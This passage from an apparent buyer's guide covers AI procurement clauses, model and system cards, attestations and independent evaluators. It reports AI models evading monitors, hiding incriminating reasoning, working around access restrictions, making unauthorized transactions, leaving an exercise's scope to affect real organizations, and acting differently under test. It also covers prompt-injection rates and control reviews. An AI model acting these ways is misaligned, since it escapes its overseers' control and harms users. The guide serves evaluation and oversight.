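The final clause expressly includes common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors, which are among the places where unlisted models are found. The March draft left these products out because it used the definition of an AI system in the Advancing American AI Act. But the final clause also opened a gap, because it doesn't normally cover a contractor's internal tools. The March draft would have required contractors to disclose, within 30 days of winning a contract, every AI system they used to perform it, and to give 30 days' notice before adding a new AI provider. Across many contracts, those disclosures would have given the government something close to a list of the models behind its services.

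One March term could have made models less safe by barring the AI system from refusing a request because of the supplier's "discretionary policies", some of which exist to stop harmful uses. GSA added that the term didn't require retraining the model. The government's dispute with Anthropic over Claude also concerned a developer's power to limit what officials do with its model. The March term was part of the licence to the government, and PSC welcomed the narrower licence in the June draft.

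The June draft also gave suppliers several protections. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists a trade-secret exception to the documentation duties, the cap on decommissioning costs, and a chance to correct a problem before termination for cause. Palantir still wanted GSA to withdraw the rule. According to Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026), Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies with major concerns about the possible exclusion of open-source AI and about the "unbiased AI principles". PSC asked for a phased introduction and a lighter compliance burden.

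GSA responded mostly by changing the text. It narrowed the flowdown, defined the kinds of open model and removed most references to the unbiased AI principles, including the ban on building in partisan judgments. A spokesperson said the agency had tried to reduce duplicate compliance work, clarify suppliers' obligations and make the clause more commercially workable. The clause now requires the supplier to make "reasonable efforts" to have the model prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and requires the model to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete. This is the closest the clause comes to a safety standard for guessing, but it is a standard for the supplier's effort, and a supplier could plausibly meet it with a model that still guesses on half the questions it can't answer.

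Opinions of the final version were mixed. In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Jessica Tillipman, who studies procurement law at George Washington University, welcomed the retreat from principles that were unworkable "both technically and contractually". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, supported testing for bias but couldn't tell what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought an official could still use the accuracy term to put political pressure on a vendor, though with less scope than before. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, which represents technology companies, saw many improvements but also several remaining obstacles to selling to the government.

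These concerns matter for safety as well as politics. An agency can use the same powers to reject a reckless AI agent or a model whose answers officials dislike. A published test with a stated pass mark would make it easier to tell these cases apart, but GSA does not require a published test or a pass mark.

### The EU, the UK and US states

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build the models into their own systems, whether or not a government is buying. This duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The documentation must cover matters such as acceptable uses, architecture, input and output formats, and training data. The required items don't include rates of guessing or reckless action.

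The seller of D would have a right to this information, but an organization that only uses D would have to get it from the seller. The Act also exempts models under a free and open-source licence, unless they are powerful enough to pose what it calls systemic risk. To qualify, a developer must publish the model's parameters and information about its architecture and use, but need not publish the training data. The EU therefore exempts some models that GSA would class as open-weight and exclude from its own exception.

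The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, offers developers a standard form for the documentation. The form marks which entries go to companies that build on the model and which go only to regulators on request. It also makes answers from different developers easier to compare, so a buyer with several models could reasonably ask each seller to use it for the entries that seller holds.

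The AI Act comes closer to setting a minimum for high-risk systems, which include many of those used in hiring. The duties for these systems, which follow a later timetable, include reaching an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. That level depends on the system's purpose, so the law gives no general number. Public buyers can turn the duties into contract terms with the EU's model contractual clauses, which a group of procurement specialists updated in March 2025. The clauses have a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. Both are voluntary and cover only the system in a single contract.

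Public bodies in Europe may also face rules on who controls the technology they buy. The European Commission has proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act with "sovereignty" requirements for the cloud services that public bodies can buy, according to Inside Government Contracts. These requirements would limit the choice of suppliers but would not show which of the remaining models is safer.

The UK relies more on guidance. Its procurement note PPN 017, from February 2025, gives officials optional questions to ask bidders about their use of AI, both in writing the bid and in providing the service. Central government departments also publish records of the algorithmic tools they use in decisions that affect the public. The questions help with individual purchases, and the records give a partial view of the tools used across departments. Neither the questions nor the records set a minimum safety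 level for models.

California has had guidelines for buying generative AI since March 2024. Bidders must disclose any generative AI in what they offer, and state departments assess its risk before they buy. Disclosure would help to reveal the model in D if the software company knows its own suppliers. As in the UK, the main effect is that someone asks about AI before the purchase.

### Procurement standards and bank supervision

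IEEE 3119, a voluntary standard from an engineering association, sets out a process for public bodies that buy AI. The process covers defining the problem, evaluating the vendor and the product, negotiating the contract and monitoring it afterwards. Monitoring is valuable because a model can change long after the purchase. The standard leaves the buyer to decide how much risk is acceptable. It also treats each procurement separately, so two departments could each apply it properly and still buy products that depend on the same flawed model.

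Bank supervisors' guidance is the clearest example among these rules of a duty to consider the combined risk of a whole fleet of models. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told banks to keep an inventory of their models, validate those they bought as well as those they built, and consider *aggregate* model risk. By this they meant the risk from models that depend on one another or share data, assumptions or methods, so that one problem affects several at once. Nagaraj and Lee's concern about AI agents that share a model follows the same reasoning.

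The supervisors wrote that guidance for statistical models, such as those that estimate whether a borrower will repay. They replaced it in April 2026 and left generative AI and AI agents outside the scope of the new version, though banks can still choose to apply the same methods to these systems. The agencies' 2023 guidance on suppliers also remains relevant because it covers the whole relationship, from the first checks to the end of the contract. It says that banks should manage their dependence on other companies, but it doesn't set a maximum failure rate for a language model.

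### Terms a private buyer can use

A private company can copy much of the GSA clause, though few companies have the government's bargaining power. A company's priorities should probably differ from GSA's. GSA wrote the clause mainly to protect data, but a company that already has good data terms gains more from knowing which model it is using and when that model changes.

The seller should name the developer and exact version of every model in the product, including those that a router or an agent may call. It should notify the buyer of every version change, not only those it considers harmful, because it can't know how a change will affect the buyer's work. It should announce planned changes in advance. Zava also recommends agreeing on when the trial period begins and how the buyer will access the new model while the old one still works. The buyer can then run the same test cases on both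 models and refuse the new one if it fails.

Any customer can stop using a model but may have to keep paying for it, and a manager facing that bill will hesitate to switch off an agent they have doubts about. A suspension term should let the buyer suspend one model or function without losing the rest of the product, and without paying for the suspended part while the seller investigates. For D, this could mean turning off the summaries and keeping the personnel records. The buyer should test that it can switch off a model or function separately before it needs to do so.

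Flowdown terms have to match what each supplier can do. A developer that hosts the model can promise notice before it changes or retires a version. The developer of a downloaded model can't reasonably promise anything to a customer it has never dealt with, so the company that runs the file, which for C is the buyer, has to take on the duty of recording its version and testing any update.

The buyer should use the same wording in every contract and send all notices to the person who keeps the register. If A's developer reports a weakened guardrail, that person can check whether D uses the same model and, if so, suspend both.

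## Reading model cards and system cards

US agencies must ask for a model card or something similar before they buy a language model, and a private buyer can usually download one for free. For most buyers, the card is the fullest account they will get of how the developer tested the model. It is fairly good evidence of whether a new version is safer than the last one, but a poor way to compare the safety of models from different developers.

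### From two pages to 319

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers attach a record of one or two pages to each model they release. The card would break down test results by group, because a model can work well on average but badly for some people. Some face-recognition systems, for example, made more errors on darker-skinned women. The card had nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats. Mitchell and colleagues wanted organizations to be able to compare candidate models by reading their cards. A page or two was enough for their two sample cards because each covered a model with one narrow job, detecting either smiles in photographs or toxic comments.

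A large language model can do thousands of jobs, so its card is longer. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that turns the documents into trading cards, puts OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra at 28,000 words. Anthropic's June card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has 319 pages, according to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), an agency's guide for programmers. Developers often call these longer documents *system cards*, because they also cover some of the safeguards around the model.

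OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has chapters on harmful requests, *jailbreaks* (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals), prompt injection, health advice, false statements, and whether the model obeys restrictions and reports its work honestly. OpenAI also discloses that Astra is its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems. According to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic's November card for those two models covers biological threats, cyberattacks, influence campaigns, prompt injection and model welfare. Mowshowitz has reviewed many such cards and now concentrates on what is new in each, as a buyer that has read the previous card can also do.

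### Comparing one risk across two cards

Indirect prompt injection is a good risk to compare because both developers test for it and it matters to the example organization. Deployment C tags mail from outsiders, and the coding agent in deployment B may also read outside text.

OpenAI reports two tests of how well its models resist malicious instructions hidden in material they read. It ran the first itself, using an automated attacker called GPT-Red. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of the attacks and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23%. Gray Swan, a company that specializes in such attacks, ran the second, using 1,810 attacks from its own collection that covered coding, tool use and computer use. It estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. The table gives both results as failure rates.

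| Test | What the percentage counts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own | Successful attacks, averaged over queries | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| Gray Swan's | At least one success in 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |

The number of attempts explains only part of the gap between the rows. If each attempt on Astra had a 0.21% chance of success, and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be 1 − 0.9979¹⁵, or about 3.1%. Gray Swan measured 8.5%, even though it tested Astra with safeguards switched on, so its attacks were probably stronger. The improvement from Sol to Astra was also larger in OpenAI's test (18-fold) than in Gray Swan's (about threefold). OpenAI used the GPT-Red approach both to train and to test Astra, so some of the larger gain may be specific to that attacker.

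In its June card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 achieved the best result so far on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection. OpenAI published its Gray Swan result for Astra three months later, so Anthropic's comparison doesn't include it. The two models may also have faced different attacks, even though both results carry the Gray Swan name. OpenAI's set came from two rounds in early 2026, and a buyer would have to check which rounds Anthropic's came from.

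Digital Applied quotes a prompt-injection rate of 0.41% in coding from the same Anthropic card, with 200 attempts per scenario. How Claude compares with Astra depends on what that rate counts. If 0.41% of individual attempts succeeded, Claude looks about twice as vulnerable as Astra did in OpenAI's own test, and an attacker making 200 independent attempts would have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. If attackers broke through in 0.41% of scenarios after 200 attempts at each, Claude looks more than twenty times as robust as Astra did in Gray Swan's test. Either way, the buyer would be comparing different attacks on different tasks.

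A buyer therefore can't use these figures to rank the two models. It would need results for both on the same attacks, with the same number of attempts and comparable safeguards, either from an outside tester or from its own trial.

Cards from a single developer are easier to compare over time, but the tests can change. OpenAI has dropped two older prompt-injection tests because recent models do too well on them for the results to be informative. Anthropic assessed Claude Sonnet 5's resistance partly with a new benchmark. OpenAI also warns that scores from its earlier cards are generally not directly comparable with the latest ones, because the policies, graders and datasets change. The most reliable comparison is between two models in the same table. Even then, the buyer needs the column for its exact model, because results can differ within a model family. In OpenAI's August figures for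 indirect attacks, Sol failed more often than Terra (3.32%) and Luna (2.94%), two models in the same family, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

### Cards for open-weight models

The organization would probably have much less to read about C, its cheap open-weight model. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Of these, 498 (99.6%) had a card and 376 (75.2%) had safety-specific fields, but only 106 (21.2%) had a card or licence that mentioned an acceptable use policy. The safety text was often buried in a general description file and often consisted of warnings such as "may generate harmful content", with no account of what the developer had tested or when the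 model failed.

The researchers measured safety content by searching the cards for keywords in twelve risk categories taken from a US government framework. The method is quick and repeatable, but some of the keywords are very common. "Capabilities" counts towards both information security and chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and "availability" also counts towards security. A card that mentions a model's "coding capabilities" could therefore count in two risk categories without mentioning a risk. Those two categories were the most common, with 288 and 256 models. The search can also miss real safety evidence, since "jailbreak" and "refusal" aren't on the list. The 75.2% appears to depend on the same search. If so, it is better read as the share of cards with some safety-related vocabulary than as the share with useful safety information.

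An earlier study suggests that the useful share is much smaller, at least among ordinary models. *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) analysed 450,000 Hugging Face cards from July 2024 and found that 14% mentioned risks. Of those, 96% had risk text identical to that in a set of 2,672 cards, so only about 0.6% of all the cards contributed distinct text about risk. The sample included many obscure models, which explains some of the difference from Chae and colleagues' findings, but popularity is a poor guide to documentation. Among the top 500, downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many governance-related keywords a card contained. The developer mattered more. Cards from Meta and Google contained many of the safety terms, while those for Alibaba's Qwen contained relatively few. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but the cards don't refer to it, so a buyer that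 chose Qwen for C could easily miss it.

For *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) read ten cards closely instead of searching for words. They checked the cards against 43 documentation requirements they had drawn from 26 guidelines on AI ethics and other sources. All ten cards explained the quality of the training or evaluation, and six assessed the risks of using the model. One described measures to make the model more robust and prevent harm. None described protections against outside attacks or for the privacy of the people in the data. Ten cards are too few to establish a rate for the whole field, but the researchers took five of them from cards that earlier studies had praised, so the sample was, if anything, better than average.

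Chae and colleagues propose a *safety card* with more specific entries. A developer would record, for example, that the model refuses 95% of direct harmful requests, along with the size and date of the test and who or what judged the answers. The developer would also name any other models that generated training data or feedback, because the new model may have picked up their weaknesses. This would help a buyer judge whether two models with different brand names are likely to fail together.

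### What developers withhold, and why

Long cards from the leading developers also have gaps. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose. The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba were in a middle group that averaged 36. The companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and how people use the models after release.

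The average in 2024 was 58, but the fall in scores since then overstates the decline in openness. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, explains that the researchers added new indicators and made several existing ones stricter. Some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

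The most important finding for a buyer is that most companies report many evaluations but often give too little detail for an outsider to repeat them. Wan and colleagues also found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. A model trained on the test questions can score well without being any better at the task.

Developers have reasonable arguments for keeping some details private. Publishing successful attacks would help attackers, and published test questions could leak into the training data of later models. Training methods are valuable to competitors, and Mitchell and colleagues accepted from the start that a card shouldn't force companies to reveal proprietary techniques. More disclosure can also make a document less useful. Chae and colleagues cite research on mandatory disclosure in which extra items crowd out the information people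 need. They think the problem is smaller for technically skilled readers, but the length of one card, 319 pages, suggests that those readers still face it.

These arguments justify withholding the attacks much more than withholding the test settings. A developer can reveal how many attempts an attacker had, whether the safeguards were on and what counted as a failure without helping anyone break in. OpenAI disclosed these details for the Gray Swan test. Developers can also mark what they leave out. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), a separate public document, has a section on the scope of its redactions.

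### Common reading errors

Buyers can mistake disclosure for safety. IBM's score of 95 measures openness and isn't evidence that its models guess less or resist attacks better. A developer that discloses test results honestly may even make its model look worse than rivals that never went through the same tests. For example, OpenAI reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to reveal incriminating information there. Astra also sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors in tests that pushed it to do so.

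For the same reason, a missing result is not evidence of good behavior. OpenAI tested whether Astra contacts unrelated agents or obeys instructions it finds on a message board. It acknowledges that none of these tests covers agents working for the same user in the same coding harness, a case that would matter to a buyer with several coding agents. Staff had already noticed such agents communicating in internal testing.

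A score of zero also has to be read in context. Astra scored 0% for going beyond its authorized target, but the tasks were unusually hard, and OpenAI acknowledges that the result is only limited evidence about other tasks. In another test, Astra ran into a warning or an access restriction and looked for a way around it 19% of the time, compared with 64% for Sol. That test mostly involved low-stakes situations and ran without OpenAI's additional safeguards. Even so, a buyer who saw only the 0% would think Astra more obedient than it is.

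Another error is to treat a model's score as a product's score. OpenAI tested its models on workplace tasks with and without a confirmation policy, which tells the agent when to stop and ask the user for approval. The percentages are the shares of tests that had a harmful unintended outcome.

| Outcome and setting | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Any such outcome, without the policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
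| Any such outcome, with the policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction, without the policy | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Unauthorized transaction, with the policy | 7.4% | 4.3% |

Users get the policy by default, but a company that builds its own agent may have to write one. The policy would matter most to a company that still runs Sol, because it cuts Sol's unauthorized transactions by about four-fifths. Anthropic describes a similar effect in its September card. Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but the safety instructions on claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat service, improved its responses. An organization that connects the model to its own software doesn't get those instructions automatically.

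The developers deliberately choose difficult cases, so none of these percentages is a failure rate for ordinary work. A buyer that multiplied its number of payments by Sol's 38% would greatly overestimate how many transactions would be unauthorized.

Cards also go out of date quickly. Free Systems lists eight OpenAI cards from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and OpenAI has since released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI revised the Astra card on three days in its first month. One revision corrected health scores from a misconfigured test, and another added an appendix on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, so a buyer of either model has to consult Astra's card. Anthropic removed a quotation from its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview the day after publishing it; the quotation had come from a different model. A buyer should therefore record both the model version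 and the date of the card it read.

Buyers sometimes need to read about more than one model to assess the one they are buying. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 relies partly on the company's earlier finding that Fable 5 posed very low alignment risk, and adds that Opus 5 is no more capable overall. To check that reasoning, the buyer has to read about Fable 5 too. The name on a card can also cover more than one configuration. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, so test results for one don't necessarily apply to the other.

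### Questions for a card

From a good card, a buyer can answer these questions:

- Which version did the developer test, and were the safeguards on?
- Which kinds of failure did the developer test for, and which are missing?
- Did this version do better than the previous one on the same test?
- What problems does the developer admit to?

Even a good card usually can't answer these:

- How often will the model fail with our data, tools and permissions?
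- Is it safer than another developer's model that took a different test?
- Had the model seen the test questions during training?
- What did the seller of our product change or switch off?
- Will the model fail on the same inputs as the others we use?

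## Judging third-party tests, audits and certificates

Buyers who don't want to rely on a developer's own card can look for an *attestation*, a statement by an outside party that a model, product or company meets a stated standard or passed a stated test. Sellers often display several together, but one assessor may have checked how the company manages its AI work, another how it protects data, and a third how a product responds to harmful requests. Governments test what models can do when misused, and a few research groups check a developer's whole argument that its models are safe.

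### Management and security certificates

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how a company manages its AI work. The company writes an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses how its systems could affect people, and chooses from 38 listed controls, giving reasons for any it leaves out. An auditor from a certification body reads the documents, then checks that staff follow them. The auditor doesn't measure how often a model fails, so a company could pass with a model that often guesses, as long as it had identified the problem, decided what to do about it and kept records.

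SOC 2 is an accountant's report on a service company's controls, based on criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every report covers security, and the company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. The auditor lists any controls that failed those tests, so a buyer learns more from the full report than from the SOC 2 badge.

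FedRAMP is the US government's security scheme for cloud services. An approved assessor checks the service against a list of controls (more than 300 at the moderate level), and the provider then reports regularly on new weaknesses. More than one agency can use the result. A newer route, FedRAMP 20x, replaces much of the paperwork with automated evidence. Like SOC 2, FedRAMP covers the protection of systems and data. It does not test whether a model makes false statements or acts recklessly.

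### A valid certificate that doesn't help

Suppose the cloud host behind deployment B, the example organization's coding agent, has a clean SOC 2 Type 2 report for October 2025 to September 2026. In November an employee asks the agent to repair a failing program, and while doing so the agent deletes a table from the live database, using credentials the buyer gave it. The host checked those credentials, encrypted the traffic and logged the deletion, so every control in the report worked as described.

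If the agent makes one unauthorized change in every 1,000 tasks, it will make about five in B's 5,000 tasks each month. The host could renew its report every year without its auditor hearing of any of them. A host that offers both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol can also give buyers of either model the same report, even though Astra kept within its authorized scope far better in OpenAI's tests.

A SOC 2 report would be much more useful for A, the letter-drafting deployment, where a leak of customer records is one of the main dangers. The buyer would need it from A's developer, since A doesn't run on B's host.

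### Tests of product behaviour

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also offers insurance for agents. It combines an audit of the seller's controls with technical tests for failures such as false statements, jailbreaks, data leaks and unsafe tool calls. This is closer to what B's owner needs to know. The company has some reason to be strict, because careless certification would lead to insurance claims, but it also earns more if more sellers seek certificates. The certificate applies to the agent as the seller set it up for testing, so it does not cover a deployment where the buyer has added write access to a live database.

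MLCommons, an industry consortium whose members include some of the developers it grades, runs a benchmark called AILuminate. The first full version, from December 2024, used 12,000 hidden prompts in twelve hazard categories, such as violent crime, self-harm and privacy. Evaluator models judged the answers. To earn the top grade, "Excellent", a system had to give unsafe answers to fewer than 0.1% of the prompts. Most of the other grades were relative to a reference system built from small open-weight models. A "Good" system could give from half to one and a half times as many unsafe answers as the reference. If the reference failed on 2% of prompts, a system that failed on 3% would still be "Good".

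The hidden prompts make it harder for developers to train on the test. But the benchmark tests chat systems with single prompts, so it wouldn't show whether C, the mail tagger, follows an instruction hidden in a customer's email, or whether B deletes files.

| Attestation | Who pays | What a buyer can see | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The certified company | The certificate and its scope | Three years, with yearly checks |
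| SOC 2 Type 2 | The audited company | The full report, usually under a confidentiality agreement | No fixed expiry, but buyers usually expect a new one each year |
| FedRAMP | The cloud provider | A public listing; agencies can see more | As long as the provider keeps up monitoring and yearly assessments |
| AIUC-1 | The agent's seller | The certificate and whatever else the seller shares | One year, with new tests every quarter |
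| AILuminate | The consortium and its members | Grades and a set of practice prompts | Until the model or the benchmark changes |

### Government tests

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) test models at public expense. They largely depend on developers' cooperation to test closed models before release, they choose what to publish, and neither certifies a model as safe.

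In September 2025, CAISI published one of the few direct safety comparisons between developers. It tested three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and open-weight gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some built with universities and other agencies. CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from their downloadable weights on its own servers, which is how the example organization runs C.

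R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests that used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American reference models. In a simulated environment, agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions that would divert them from the user's task. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cybersecurity tasks than the best DeepSeek model, and one American model matched DeepSeek's best across 13 benchmarks at 35% lower cost on average.

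CAISI's parent department had an interest in the outcome, and the Commerce Secretary presented the evaluation as proof that American AI dominates. Some of the gap may also come from extra filters on the servers where developers run their closed models, rather than from the models themselves. But anyone can download the DeepSeek weights and repeat the tests, and a gap of 94% to 8% is too large to dismiss as bias. The hijacking result is the relevant one for C, though a hijacked tagger that can only add tags does much less damage than a hijacked agent with email access.

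The comparison is also more than a year old. DeepSeek has since released V4, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, and a buyer can't assume that V4 fails at the same rates as R1-0528. CAISI's later evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, dealt mainly with capability and censorship.

Government tests can also reveal problems that the testers weren't looking for. AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organizations. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as was its standard practice at the time. AISI itself made the incident public.

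Nine out of 43 runs is 21%, and with so few runs the 95% confidence interval is roughly 11% to 35%, assuming the runs were independent. The model was attempting an attack, as instructed, without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models such as Fable 5, so these figures are not failure rates for office work. The result is still a good reason to limit the network access of any agent built on a similar model, because the model left the intended scope while doing a task it had permission to do.

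### METR's review of Anthropic's risk argument

Some evaluators examine a developer's reasoning instead of running a fixed test. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered catastrophic harm from its models as of 15 July. In it, Anthropic made eight main claims about the danger from *misalignment*, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Some were about what the models could do undetected, and others about how likely hidden misalignment was and whether safeguards would contain it.

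On 20 October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's alignment training and safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

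If the risk is low because the models can't yet do enough damage, each more capable model weakens the argument that the risk is low. The review therefore gives a buyer little assurance about Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. Jurkovic and colleagues also describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. They changed some wording after Anthropic's comments but none of their conclusions.

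A buyer who reads only that a reviewer agreed with a developer's safety claim can't tell whether the reviewer found the developer's evidence convincing. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February claim that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticized for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the claim because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, and wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's report.

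*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how Anthropic's public and private reports differed in the next round. In the public report, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private one, it put its central estimate just under two and allowed that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the July models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

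METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR could publish its main conclusions freely. Anthropic said the redacted information could help other developers move faster. That is plausible, but readers have to trust METR's judgment of evidence they can't see.

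### What evaluators may see and publish

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Until then, evaluators usually tested a nearly finished model for a short time. METR (2026), for example, had ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for its pre-release assessment. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with one employee.

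*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, argues that testing the finished model isn't enough. A model can do harm inside the developer's company before release, much of the risk depends on the company's controls, and a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Apollo tests models for covert behavior against their developers, so it gains if developers agree to embed evaluators. For an ordinary buyer, tests of the finished model are still the more direct evidence about everyday failures such as guessing. But a buyer can't tell from outside whether a model behaves well only under test, so evidence from training and internal use would be valuable.

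Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced what it calls employee-like access for METR. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), METR's six staff members have company equipment, a workspace and internal tools. OpenAI chose four assessors with narrower jobs. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they are Apollo, METR, Transluce, which studies model behaviour, and Goodfire, which analyses models' internal workings. The terms for three of the teams show how much the agreements differ:

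| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Employee-like | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems | A handful of models and selected internal evaluations |
| Subject | Risk assessments of the company | Whether models try to subvert oversight, and whether anyone would notice | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
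| Company's control over publication | Can require narrow redactions, but has no veto | Can request redactions of confidential information | Can request redactions and bars results on internal-only models |
| Evaluator's protection | Can disclose that redactions affected its findings | Can explain how redactions and refusals affected its findings | Can disclose this too, and sends the full findings to a board committee |

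The lack of a veto is a real change from the terms of METR's October review, and *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) presents it as the main news. The change doesn't apply to all of Anthropic's evaluators. Others, such as the consultancy Accenture and the biosecurity group SecureBio, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually frank about the pilot's limits. It says that Transluce's access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on any request for more access, though Transluce will publish its requests and any refusals. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. The pilot also bars results about internal-only models, which matters a great deal to the public but less to buyers, who can't buy those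 models.

An extra restriction applies to what OpenAI employees tell Apollo, which it can publish only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain its limits as essential to the deal.

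Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that OpenAI has fallen short of a pledge by its chief executive, Sam Altman, to match Anthropic's employee-level access. The criticism seems fair, at least for this first phase. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

Before the terms of Anthropic's arrangement with METR came out, Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that METR had too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, which METR acknowledges, and that Anthropic could withdraw its access at any time. An accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside. Anthropic's criteria exclude evaluators who hold its shares or depend on it financially, but not those with friends there. METR's published criticism is some evidence that it can resist the pressure.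 The objection about access is harder to answer, because an evaluator that wants to keep its access has a reason to be tactful.

Even a fully independent evaluator would lack agreed methods. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. Companies also rarely make standardized claims that an auditor could check. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims, which evaluators would publicly try to verify or disprove. If several developers made the same claims, buyers could compare the results.

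### Audit cards

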